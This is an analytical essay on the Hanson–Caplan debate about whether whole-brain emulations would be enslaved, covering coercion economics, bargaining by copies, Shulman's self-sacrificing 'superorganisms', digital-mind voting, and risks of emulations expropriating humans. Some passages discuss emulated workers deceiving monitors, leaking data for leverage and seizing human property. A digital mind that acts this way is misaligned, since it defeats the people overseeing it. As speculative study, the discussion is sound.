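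The figure of 10 per cent is slightly low for the whole country. The History Guy's *Civil War* gives 12.8 per cent for 1860. Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* gives that year's census figures by region. Slaves made up 47 per cent of the population in the Lower South, 29 per cent in the Upper South and 13 per cent in the border states, which comes to about 32 per cent across all the slave states.

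A third of the population is a minority, but too large a one to dismiss as a marginal workforce. Slavery was also profitable. In *Slavery in the United States*, the economic historian Jenny Bourne estimates that the country's nearly four million slaves had a market value of close to $4 billion just before the Civil War, or about $1,000 each, and says their owners earned returns comparable to those on other assets. Buyers would not have paid such prices for people who produced only enough to cover their own keep. Hanson accepts that full control was probably especially productive on plantations, so the American South supports his argument only for other kinds of work.

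Hanson estimated that about 0.3 per cent of the world's people are slaves today, mostly through debt bondage. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), the latest estimate from the International Labour Organization, Walk Free and IOM, puts the figure slightly higher, at 27.6 million people in forced labour on any given day in 2021, or 3.5 in every thousand. Forced labour here means work that someone has not freely agreed to do and does under threat of a penalty, which covers more than legal ownership.

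The most common way to coerce people in forced labour is to withhold their wages, so that they stay for fear of losing what they have earned. This affects 36 per cent of them, while confinement and physical violence are less common. These figures show what abusive employers do, which may not be what gets the most work out of people. But they suggest that an owner who wanted to coerce an emulation might start by withholding its pay.

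### Whether fear works in complicated jobs

Hanson expects emulations to do complicated jobs, partly because automation would keep taking over the simple ones. He told Caplan that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. He thinks full control might suit some parts of a very large economy, but that in most jobs debt would give an owner nearly everything slavery could, without harming motivation as slavery does.

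One difficulty is that workers know things about their jobs that their owners don't. If the accountant's copy notices that an invoice looks forged, it can keep quiet, and the owner can't punish it for hiding a forgery nobody else has seen. The copy is more likely to speak up if it keeps a share of the money it saves.

The workers' personalities matter here because a docile copy might speak up without being paid or threatened. Hanson thinks agreeableness is the only trait associated with docility that suggests better work in most jobs today. He also reports that research on choosing employees and on choosing slaves puts little emphasis on docility. But according to his survey, slave buyers in the American South paid more for health, artisan skills, and a guarantee that a slave would not run away. That guarantee is a rough measure of docility, so buyers may have valued docility more than he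 suggests.

Caplan replied on Econlib that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. An employee can resign if his manager hits him, so these studies can't show how someone who couldn't quit would respond. Caplan thinks terror would work on such people even in complex jobs. When Hanson asked who believed that torture would make the world's most productive people more productive in the long run, Caplan said he did, provided they could not quit.

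Caplan is right about the limits of the research, but the history of slavery covers some of the workers it leaves out. Owners of skilled and household slaves could legally use pain, yet they often combined punishment with rewards. Caplan answers that those owners had to guess what each slave could do, while an emulation's owner could test copies and set quotas to match.

This would work for tasks whose output an owner can count. If tests showed that the accountant's copy could check 60 invoices an hour, a quota of 58 would be achievable, and a copy that fell short would probably be slacking. But the copy could meet the quota by checking carelessly. To prevent that, the owner would have to recheck a sample, and would still not know what a more interested accountant might have found. Knowing a worker's ability helps the owner less when the most valuable part of the job is noticing something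 nobody expected.

Caplan's main example of complex work under terror is the Soviet nuclear programme. He says Stalin's top scientists worked under threat of death, could not flee, and quickly produced a bomb. He accepts that Soviet and Nazi labour camps were normally unproductive, but argues that their main purpose was to crush enemies.

The example is evidence that people can do difficult scientific work under threat of death, but it does not show that the threat improved their work. Scientists in the United States who were free to resign had built a bomb four years earlier, and Soviet spies had passed on details of its design. The Soviet scientists may also have worked hard because they thought their country needed the weapon. Caplan calls it "just one example, but a powerful one", though a comparison group would make it stronger evidence.

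If pain makes people work better, freedom might not protect emulations from it. In the discussion under Hanson's post, one reader suggested that a free emulation could hire a service to watch it and hurt it whenever it slacked. If this raised output, emulations willing to do it would take work from the rest. Hanson answered that slavery had been available to competing farming societies for 10,000 years, and that most wild animals are not constantly in pain. The reader replied that monitoring workers and applying pain would have been much more expensive for farmers than for an emulation's owner, and that wild animals do live under constant threat. Whether history is a good guide therefore depends partly on how cheaply an owner could watch emulations.

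### Supervising a worker who is a thousand times faster

Owners would still need to supervise copies they had tested, and Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment under Caplan's July post that a human owner could do so only rarely. If an emulation ran 1,000 times faster than a human, a daily check would come about once every 2.7 years of its life, close to McCluskey's estimate. If the owner skipped a weekend, the accountant's copy could spend more than five years on a mistake before anyone noticed.

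The problem would be worse at the top of a company. McCluskey thought the most senior emulated managers would do something like millennia of work between inspections. A firm that made them wait for human approval would change too slowly to compete with one that gave its managers more discretion, or with a start-up owned by emulations. Competition might therefore push human owners to give up control.

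An owner could instead use emulated overseers, who would see the workers as often as a human manager sees staff. Suppose an overseer costs 1,000 a year to run, the same as a worker, and watches ten workers. Supervision then adds 100 a year to the cost of each worker, which hardly matters if the worker brings in 50,000 but makes slavery unprofitable if the worker brings in 1,050.

An overseer would also need a reason to care about the job. McCluskey expected emulated managers and their staff to sympathize with each other, so an owner might look for an overseer who believed that emulations have no feelings that matter. But McCluskey wondered why such a manager would care about its own future. If it didn't, threats and promises might do little to motivate it.

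Software could do some of the watching more cheaply, but another reader commenting on Hanson's post pointed out that if emulations earned only 0.1 per cent more than they cost to run, monitoring that added 0.1 per cent to costs would use up the whole gain. The same reader described how an owner could make it cheaper to keep emulations afraid. The owner could punish one emulation harshly for a long time, then copy it and only pretend to be ready to punish the copies. The owner would pay for the harsh training once and could spread the cost over a million copies.

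This trick would work best on short jobs, because a copy that runs for an afternoon and is then deleted has little chance to learn that nobody is watching. Over several years, a copy could make a small mistake on purpose, see that nothing happens, and try a larger one. An owner could prevent this by restoring the copy to its original state every night, but that would also erase everything it had learned about its clients.

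Caplan's case therefore looks strongest for short, repeatable tasks whose results are easy to check, and Hanson's for jobs that depend on judgement and years of experience. Neither can say how much of an emulation economy each kind of work would make up. Copying might create many more of the short tasks, since a firm could divide a long job among copies that each last a few hours.

### When owning a worker saves almost nothing

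An owner might keep slaves who work badly if they are cheap enough. In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) hypothesized that this can happen where land is plentiful. If there is enough good land for any peasant to start a farm, a landowner who wants to hire one must pay about as much as the peasant could make alone, which leaves the landowner nothing to live on. But if the law forbids peasants to leave, landowners no longer have to compete for them and can take whatever the peasants produce above subsistence. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two of them can.

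His main example was Russia, where the government needed a large army and paid its soldiers in land. The land was useless to them without peasants to work it, and peasants were leaving the central provinces for newly conquered territory. The peasants had been free before 1550 but had become serfs a hundred years later.

But as the population grows and land becomes scarce, wages fall until a free worker, who is less trouble to manage, costs hardly more than a slave. Domar wrote that owning people then becomes pointless, and slaves "become free provided they stay poor".

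He also gave a condition under which an owner should prefer free workers, *Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws*. Here *Pf* and *Ps* are what a free worker and a slave produce, *Wf* is the free worker's wage and *Ws* is the cost of keeping the slave. The condition holds when the output lost through slavery is worth more than the money it saves.

In Hanson's lawyer example, competition for workers makes a free emulation's pay equal to what it produces, and any emulation costs 1,000 a year to run. So a slave is worth running if it produces more than 1,000 a year. The table shows how little that is at first, leaving out the cost of supervision.

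| Pay of a free emulation | Wages saved by owning one | Output at which a slave breaks even, as a share of a free worker's |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,000 | 2% |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

In the bottom row of the table, owning an emulation saves nothing, which supports Hanson's claim that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery. But he roughly estimates that a free emulation might still earn 4,000, and at that wage an owner could profit from a slave who did only a third as much work. Slavery would lose its financial appeal only if wages fell much closer to subsistence.

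Even at subsistence, Domar's argument does not refute Caplan, because it assumes that slaves produce no more than free workers. If terror or docility changed output by 1 per cent, slavery would be more or less profitable than free labour by 10 a year per worker, depending on the direction of the change. One reader of Hanson's post thought that even a slight preference among customers for the work of free emulations, or a small legal obstacle to slavery, would then be enough to end it. That is plausible if the two kinds of worker are almost equally productive.

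Domar's hypothesis also fails one well-known historical test. The Black Death made labour scarce in England after 1348, so on his theory serfdom should have returned, but Domar admitted that it did not. According to Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018), Postan, and later North and Thomas, argued that scarcity helped the peasants, and that serfdom declined because they could move to vacant farms or to workshops in the towns. Brenner rejected the idea that labour scarcity explained serfdom at all. Domar's own explanation was political. He suggested that English landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move.

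The first emulations would also be scarce, so free ones could command high wages and owners would have the most to gain from enslaving them. Firms might compete to hire them, as English landowners competed for peasants. But a peasant could walk to an empty farm at night, while an emulation can't leave unless somebody sends its file to another computer and runs it there. Scarcity would therefore help emulations less than it helped peasants, unless the law gave them a right to move. The danger of slavery would be greatest in the early years, and laws passed then could outlast the high wages that made slavery attractive.

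In hard times, people have sometimes sold themselves into slavery to avoid starving. Hanson thinks a free emulation that could no longer afford to run at full speed could stay free by running more slowly instead.

Another reader was less optimistic about freedom at subsistence. The owner of a computer would usually make more by renting it to an ambitious free emulation than by running a slave on it. But the owner could take nearly all the emulation's earnings as rent, because its only alternative would be not to run at all. The emulation would also lose its place if a copy of someone else offered more for the hardware. It might well resent its landlord for this.

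### What competition might remove

Owners who found that free emulations worked better might still want to change them. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander feared that competition would gradually remove anything people value that does not add to output. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The batteries' inventor wants to help humanity, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice.

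In Alexander's scenario, which he takes partly from the writer Nick Land, a company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design program and its executive with a management program, and saves money each time. Later its shareholders are automated banks, and its batteries power lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing but no longer benefits anybody. Alexander places emulations partway to this outcome. They would have lost their bodies and ordinary parenthood, and might next lose their free time and then the ability to let their minds wander at work. Once employers had made full use of such changes, he saw "almost no interesting difference" between a world of emulations and one with no people in it.

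Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Human mental habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks employers would do better to repair and adapt them than to start from scratch. Breaks seem to help even motivated workers, and people whose minds wander can notice problems or opportunities outside the immediate task. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who also build relationships.

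This is a good reason to doubt that the earliest emulations would be mindless, and Hanson claims little more than that. He agrees that the most competitive minds would differ somewhat from present ones, and says he can't offer long-term assurances. A reader of his reply pointed out that the pressure to alter emulations would be strong. Suppose researchers alter an emulation so that it does the same work with 10 per cent less computing, and charge 5 per cent of its wages for a licence. If the original costs 1,000 a year to run, an employer would pay 900 for the computing and 50 for the licence, saving 50 a year on every copy. The altered emulation could take over its industry, and the researchers could use the fees to look for further savings.

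Hanson's argument for keeping human habits applies only to those that help an emulation work. Thinking about the children might keep the accountant's copy patient with difficult clients, or it might just use up computing time. A firm could find out by removing the habit from a few copies and comparing their accounts with those of the other copies. If the altered copies did equally good work for less money, a competitive firm would have no reason to restore the habit.

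## What emulations and humans could each threaten

How much a worker can gain by refusing to work depends on how much the refusal costs the owner. An emulation's refusal may cost its owner very little, however valuable its work is. For example, a firm that can compare two versions of the accountant's copy and keep the cheaper one has little reason to bargain with either.

### What one copy can withhold

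Suppose the accountant's copy earns its owner 40 a year after running costs. (The figures in this bargaining example are illustrative.) If nobody else could do the work, a refusal would cost the owner all 40, and the copy could ask for a large share. But if the owner can start an identical copy for 1, the owner's outside option is worth 39. The first copy can then bargain for at most 1, because the owner would replace it rather than pay more.

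If every copy of the accountant refuses together, the owner has to turn to another clan. If the next-best clan would earn the owner 30 for the same job, 10 is open to bargaining.

| Who refuses | What the owner could still earn | Open to bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 39 | 1 |
| The whole clan | 30 | 10 |
| Every clan that can do the work | 0 | 40 |

The last column shows the most a worker could get. An even split would give 0.5 to a lone copy and 5 to a copy backed by its clan.

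A human accountant who resigns takes her skills with her, but an emulation that resigns, even to run on another firm's computers, leaves behind a saved file that its old owner can start again. A right to resign would therefore free one copy without making it much harder to replace. A right to forbid new copies would strengthen an emulation's bargaining position more. Hanson expects emulations with such a veto to feel a stronger ownership of their existence. They could also charge for permission to copy them. If nobody else in the clan would take the job, the veto would raise the amount open to bargaining from 1 to 10.

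### Bargaining with a saved file

The example assumes that the replacement agrees to work. An identical copy in the same situation would probably refuse for the same reasons, so the owner would need to restore a version saved before the trouble began. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so the owner would have many versions to choose from. But restoring an earlier version removes experience along with grievances. If the accountant's copy grew resentful over two years of working with the same clients, going back two years would also erase what it had learned about them. If that knowledge is worth 5, replacing the copy costs 6 instead of 1, and the copy has 6 to bargain over.

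A restored copy does not remember that an earlier one refused, so it cannot build a reputation for toughness as a human negotiator can. The owner, however, keeps notes. To find out how little the accountant will accept, the owner could offer one copy two free hours a day, a second copy one hour and a third none. If one fresh copy in five accepted the worst terms, finding it would take five attempts on average and cost about 5. The owner could then save the copy that had agreed and make more of it for 1 each.

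A copy might guess that it was not the first. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they cannot tell from reality. He thinks an emulation in an unusual situation would suspect it was in such a simulation and behave especially loyally. A copy that cared about its successors might instead refuse a bad offer, hoping the owner would make them a better one.

Pausing a striking emulation makes it cheaper for the owner to wait out the strike. In an ordinary strike both sides lose income, and the side with more savings can hold out longer. The owner of a paused emulation saves its running costs, and the emulation cannot use the time to look for other work or win public support. The pause still costs the owner 40 a year if nobody replaces the copy. This loss would matter little in a quiet month but a great deal on the day before a tax deadline, so a sensible copy would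 refuse to work then.

If a copy wants to go on living, deletion gives it the worst possible outside option. But Hanson expects the most copied workers to be people who do not dread deletion. That attitude would make them willing to take short jobs and would also give them little reason to give in to a threat of deletion. An owner would have to threaten something else, such as pain, or harm to copies they cared about.

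A copy's best threats are to do damage that the owner cannot undo by restoring the copy. If the accountant's copy sends a client list to a journalist, the owner can erase the copy's memory of this, but the journalist will still have the list. The owner could prevent this by cutting the copy off from the outside world, but an accountant who cannot send emails or make payments is probably worth less than 40.

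### When the whole clan refuses

In Hanson's book, clans negotiate over pay as a unit. He thinks copies would trust their clan more than people trust their families or identical twins, and that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. A clan well ahead of its nearest rival might then keep its members' pay above the cost of running them. In 2016, a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether pay would be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above that cost. Someone replying, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10 per cent would be typical.

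Hanson explained in a discussion on Overcoming Bias that a clan could protect its margin by contract. The clan pays for training and marketing, and in return each new copy agrees to give the clan a fraction of its wages. A copy that took a job paying only its running cost would have nothing to give, so the contract rules such jobs out.

One reader asked why a copy would keep to the contract if the alternative was to stop running. It would rather work for less than the clan allowed, and would have little to lose by breaking its promise. A single defector would be enough to destroy the margin, because an employer could copy it to fill every job, whereas a human strikebreaker fills only one. Pay would fall to running cost for everyone except the original defector, who might have sold the right to copy it for a good price. The reader also doubted that clans could solve the problem by owning their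 members, because the data they had to secure would also be a clever mind trying to escape.

Hanson answered that clans have to recover the cost of training and marketing, so those without such contracts go bankrupt and the others survive. This explains why a clan would need to enforce its contracts but not how it could. Courts could forbid employers to run unlicensed copies, much as they now protect software. A clan's gains from a strike would then depend heavily on the law.

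Another reader thought that a clan's interests might differ from its members'. If a new technology appeared, the most efficient plan might be to teach one member to use it, switch off the others and make new copies from that one. Members with an ordinary human wish to survive would vote against this. Hanson replied that members so alike were in the best position to control their organisation.

### Copies that accept deletion for the group

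A clan whose members were willing to be switched off for the common good would have neither of these problems. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour such groups. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

Shulman begins by noting that people do much better work when they are rested and interested than they do on average. An operator could save an emulation at its best, run a fresh copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, one copy would learn the background, and the operator would save it and reuse it for the remaining pieces.

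Experiments could bring larger gains. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the most successful and delete the rest. It could also try changes to the emulation software that would leave most subjects impaired or mentally ill but make a few more productive. Copies that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape, while members of a superorganism would take part willingly.

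Shulman argues that a group could learn exactly where an emulation's loyalties lay by testing it in staged situations and inspecting its software. Every new copy made from the emulation's saved state would start with the same loyalties, and the group could delete each copy before experience changed them. Members could then trust one another without courts. For instance, they could refrain from flooding the market with copies of themselves, whereas Hanson's clans would need a contract to prevent this.

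Some people already have attitudes that would help them accept deletion as emulations. Someone who thinks survival is a matter of psychological continuity may not mind being deleted if a nearly identical copy carries on. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her plans. Shulman adds that even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about each other.

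Finally, competition could make superorganisms the majority in an unregulated economy, because where pay barely covers the cost of hardware, a modest advantage is enough to outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned them might fall behind one that did not. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That prospect would deter people who valued their own lives, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies, so the losses would be no worse for it than everyday deletion. He thinks only some form of global governance could stop the trend towards superorganisms.

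A superorganism would be an excellent workforce for an owner whose aims it shared. It would be a very difficult opponent for anyone else, because no member would break a strike to save its own life.

Hanson doubted this argument in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He noted that teams and firms share values much more closely than nations do, and that animals show a similar pattern. He argued that shared values don't guarantee good coordination, and that detecting and removing disagreements among minds that have adapted to different circumstances may take a lot of resources. He also argued that making every worker a short-lived copy of one central mind would slow innovation. Copies that have learned different jobs may be hard to merge, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already made people loyal to small teams, so he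 suspected that increasing loyalty further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

He thought emulations could get most of the same gains through property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. People who would accept such a deal peacefully should be easier to find than people devoted to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights within a clan would take little extra effort.

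Hanson's point about specialists is strong for jobs that take years to learn. It is weaker for short tasks, and in his later book he expects copies that last a working day or less to do most of the work. Both men therefore foresee enormous numbers of short-lived workers, but they disagree about whether these workers would accept their end because of a deal or out of devotion to their group. This matters to an owner because a copy that is only keeping a bargain might abandon it for a better offer. Hanson allows that workers copied from the same intensely trained emulation would find it a bit easier to coordinate. That might be enough for a strike at one firm but not for a revolution.

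### Votes and claims that multiply

Emulations could also gain power without refusing to work, if the law gave each of them what it gives each human. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines the claims of "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Some of the routes it describes require redesigning a mind, for example to feel more intense pleasure. A faithful copy of the accountant would have no unusual capacity for pleasure, but it would need few resources to run, and it could run fast and multiply. Most of the extra claim would therefore belong to the copies as a group. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful case for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce.

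They apply this to a universal basic income, a common proposal for helping people who lose their jobs to machines. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country pays each of its million inhabitants 20,000 a year, for a total of 20 billion. If 19 million emulations then become entitled to equal shares, everyone gets 1,000, which is just enough to run an emulation but would leave a human destitute. Sharing the money according to how much good it did would be worse for humans, since almost all of it would go to the emulations. Raising the budget would help only until somebody made more copies.

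Voting raises the same problem. If each copy had a vote, emulations would soon be an overwhelming majority and could change the system of property by ordinary legislation, so expropriation would not require violence.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should find the third option about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that ordinary humans might find the third option at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

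An offer of 0.01 per cent of the economy would be a very poor one for humans until the economy had grown 10,000-fold, when their share would match today's entire economy. That would take a little over 13 months if output doubled every month, as Hanson assumes. At 6 per cent a year, roughly twice the current rate and more than Caplan expects, it would take about 158 years.

To keep the largest group from deciding everything, Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules that people might accept for themselves if they could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Would-be parents might have to post a bond large enough to support their offspring, or the state might issue a limited number of permits. Anyone who made duplicates of herself might have to share her vote with them, so an accountant and her 99 copies would each have a hundredth of a vote.

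If a clan's copies shared one vote, there would be no incentive to make copies before an election, but a clan of a million workers would have no more say than one retired human, which could become a serious grievance. In his book, Hanson agrees that one vote per emulation would work badly and considers weighting votes by speed, but that would need intrusive monitoring and would leave slow humans with very little influence. Bonds and permits could also help emulations bargain for higher pay. If they raised the cost of replacing a worker from 1 to 6, a lone copy would have 6 to bargain over.

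Humans would also have to keep these rules in force after emulations outnumbered them. Shulman's 2010 paper describes emulated police who could do this. They would all be copies of a single trusted state, and their superiors would replace them before their values changed. Governments that distrusted each other could enforce treaties with joint teams of emulated inspectors, who would regularly be restored to saved states so that they couldn't take secrets home. Shulman warns that the same methods could sustain a permanent totalitarian state.

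Shulman and Bostrom suggest instead creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the arrangement. They ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to consent, note that programmers who build a mind from scratch have to give it some preferences, and hope that designers could avoid inner conflict. Neither the point about preferences nor the hope helps much with the accountant's copy, which already has its own preferences and might feel torn if someone added a desire to protect human property. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat that human norms will not always suit digital minds, because their natures may differ from ours. An emulation has a human character, so the strongest reason for special rules is how easily it can multiply.

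A different approach would give each side whatever its bargaining power could secure. Shulman and Bostrom object that this comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and offers no guidance to people who care about the vulnerable. Under this approach, the accountant's copy would deserve almost nothing because its owner could replace it for 1.

### Whether a minimum wage would lead to slavery

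A minimum wage could give a lone copy higher pay than it could bargain for, but Hanson argues in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, that it would also make slavery more tempting. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who in 2006 explained Russian serfdom much as Domar had. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, each hidden slave saves its owner $90 a year. Hanson fears that this profit would tempt pirates, whose slaves would be very hard to find without constant inspection, like John Smith's hidden copies in the debate with Hughes. He thinks letting wages fall to near running cost would be far safer.

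One reader commenting on Overcoming Bias doubted that inspection could work even in principle, because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program does and a criminal could keep the computation encrypted while it ran. Another argued that low wages would not end slavery, and counted it as slavery at any wage if the hardware's owner deletes an emulation for refusing to work. The reader contrasted this with a lazy man who starves for lack of money, since nobody is killing him.

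Hanson is right about the incentive, but penalties would weaken it. If inspectors found one hidden slave in a hundred each year, a fine of more than $9,000 would outweigh a gain of $90. That might deter a large firm with a reputation and money to lose, though perhaps not a thief with a stolen scan. Any other way of raising pay above running cost would create the same incentive. If a clan won higher wages by striking, stolen copies of its members would become more valuable, and an employer with a stolen copy would no longer have to deal with the clan.

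### A small risk repeated a hundred times

All this bargaining assumes that humans keep what they own, and Caplan doubted that they would for long. In his review, he supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, and said that the chance per human year would then be around 40 per cent. He did not say how many generations he was counting, but the figure implies about 100 a year. The chance that at least one of 100 generations would expropriate humanity is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 per cent. If the chance per generation were 0.1 per cent, the chance per year would be about 10 per cent.

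| Risk in each generation | 40 generations | 100 generations | 200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |

If emulations run at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasts 25 subjective years, 40 generations pass in each calendar year. The last column covers two calendar years at the rate that Caplan's figure of 0.5 per cent implies. He gave no evidence for that figure and seems to have chosen it because it sounds reassuringly small.

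Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had offered a hope and "few guarantees". He did not dispute the arithmetic in that reply or suggest how large the risk is.

The calculation treats the generations as independent, as though each one decided afresh whether to expropriate humans. In practice, many of the same laws and individuals would carry over between generations. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that emulations are reliably peaceful and a 10 per cent chance that they are hostile enough for each generation to have a 5 per cent chance of expropriating humans. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5 per cent, but the cumulative risk over 100 generations is only about 10 per cent, because peaceful emulations would never expropriate humans.

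The risk might also change over time. Caplan expected it to rise, as he wrote in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Econlib. If it averaged 1 per cent per generation over the 100 generations, the cumulative risk would be 63 per cent. The risk could instead fall if respect for property became a habit. If it started at 0.5 per cent and halved every ten generations, the cumulative risk would be about 10 per cent.

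Emulations would also need something to gain from seizing humans' wealth. Humans' sudden wealth, which Caplan stresses, would make them an obvious target. But in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson expects humans' share of total wealth to shrink, because they would invest less well than emulations and spend more of their returns. Emulations could multiply their own wealth tenfold by seizing humans' property if humans owned 90 per cent of all wealth, but if humans owned 1 per cent, emulations would gain only about 1 per cent and might lose more than that in the disorder. The temptation would therefore be greatest early on, when many emulations would still remember human families.

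Most emulations might gain little even from a successful seizure. If copying remained cheap, pay would fall back towards the cost of running an emulation, and the profits would go to whichever emulations now owned the computers. The accountant's copy, for example, would still have an owner, but it would be an emulation instead of a human.

Humans' most powerful threat would be to switch the computers off. An owner could easily replace one deleted accountant, but humans who lived on the profits of emulated labour could not replace the whole emulation economy. Each day that humans spent deciding would also give the emulations years of subjective time to prepare.

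## Whether humans would recognise an emulation's claims

An emulation with no power over its owner might still find allies. Customers could boycott the firm, or voters could make it pay wages, if they thought the emulation was a person who could be mistreated. Caplan expects hardly anyone to think so, while Hanson expects emulations to convince most people quickly, just by talking to them.

### What Caplan thinks sympathy prevents

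In July 2016, Hanson attempted an "ideological Turing test" by trying to state Caplan's view so accurately that Caplan would accept it as his own. Caplan marked the attempt line by line on Econlib. He agreed that he regards sympathy, even between strangers, as a huge influence on how societies turn out. Hanson had also listed what he thought Caplan expected to happen without sympathy.

| What would happen without sympathy, as Hanson put it | Caplan's mark | Caplan's comment |
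|---|---|---|
| Courts would often favour different sides | Correct | None |
| Managers would know much better who was doing a good job | Partly correct | Managers are mainly squeamish about acting on what they know |
| The United States would invade and enslave Canada tomorrow | Incorrect | There are prudential reasons not to |
| The victors in most wars would enslave the losers | Partly correct | They would after an abject defeat, but most wars do not end in one |
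| Owners today would make far more from slaves than from the same people working freely | Correct | A free worker can credibly threaten to quit |
| Owners would have treated household, craft and city slaves much more harshly | Partly correct | Sympathy protected household slaves, but the others benefited from owners' ignorance of what they could produce |
| Most people today would be slaves | Incorrect | That would take many major wars ending in abject defeat |

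Caplan believes that the United States would not enslave Canadians even if it could profit by doing so, and that few Americans would consider it. He also thinks slaves would be profitable today. If he is right on both points, the freedom of people in rich countries depends largely on other people's sympathy, which emulations would lack.

Hanson had supposed that Caplan expected people to care about emulations roughly as much as about other mammals. Caplan replied that he expected worse, "closer to the way we treat videogame characters", because the difference between animals and machines strongly influences human feelings. As evidence, he cited episodes of the television series *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change at once when a character who looks human turns out to be a machine.

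A reader named Kenny objected that television episodes are extremely weak evidence. He recalled a short story in which a cleaning robot shrieked when hit and bled when punctured, and a human character felt terrible guilt for hurting it. He also asked whether people would really be harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and contact their local representatives. Hanson later cited the robots in *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*, which he thinks people see as creatures they should avoid hurting. Fiction does not help much to settle whether people would sympathise with such machines, since a scriptwriter can make an audience feel either way.

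### A bet on what people would say

In July 2017, Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on the result of a survey. He had been discussing a ten-year-old paper on how people attribute minds to different beings. Caplan's description of the paper matches *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which visitors to a website compared 13 characters two at a time, for a total of 78 pairs. The characters included a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot designed to be sociable. Each survey asked about one of 18 mental capacities or about a personal judgement, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

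The ratings for many capacities rose and fell together, so two scores were enough to summarise them. One score, which Gray and colleagues called Experience, combined hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven similar capacities, and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. The other, Agency, combined self-control, memory, planning and four more, and accounted for 8 per cent.

People's reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with its Experience score (0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match) and only weakly with its Agency score (0.26). Judgements about who deserved punishment followed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.82 for Agency and 0.22 for Experience. The accountant's copy would obviously be able to plan, remember and communicate. If people accepted this but doubted that it felt anything, they might punish it for fraud and not mind hurting it.

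In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson attributed the robot's low Experience score to low ratings for capacities such as pain, pleasure, rage and desire. This explains little, because the score is calculated from those ratings. More usefully, he argued that emulations would be more articulate and expressive than most humans, and so could quickly convince people that they had such capacities. The robot in the survey, Kismet, was a mechanical head that could make faces and babble but could not hold a conversation. Because it was the only robot among the 13 characters, the survey cannot show whether people rated it low for being a machine or for being a very simple one. Hanson's bet was that if a larger survey included characters like those in *Westworld*, people would think they should avoid hurting those characters.

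Caplan declined the bet for three reasons. He puts little trust in any single academic paper, especially one on a strange topic, because he expects such topics to interest only certain kinds of researchers. He also found Hanson's reading of the paper unconvincing, and so saw little connection between the bet and how humans would treat emulations. Finally, he thought that people who said in a survey that emulations were as human as themselves might not act on that view, much as most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat.

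A reader named Tiago argued that the first reason should have made Caplan more willing to bet, because a careful new survey would expose a biased result. That would be true if Caplan trusted the new survey, but he had said that if a topic was strange enough, he would give little weight to all the research on it combined.

After studying the paper, Caplan was "completely flabbergasted" by Hanson's reaction to it. In a follow-up on Econlib (2017), he noted that the robot's Experience score was close to zero, below the dead woman's, and that only God scored in the same range. He offered to bet up to $500 at even odds that if somebody repeated the study with an emulation among the characters, the emulation would score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hanson did not like the bet, and they had not agreed on terms when Caplan wrote.

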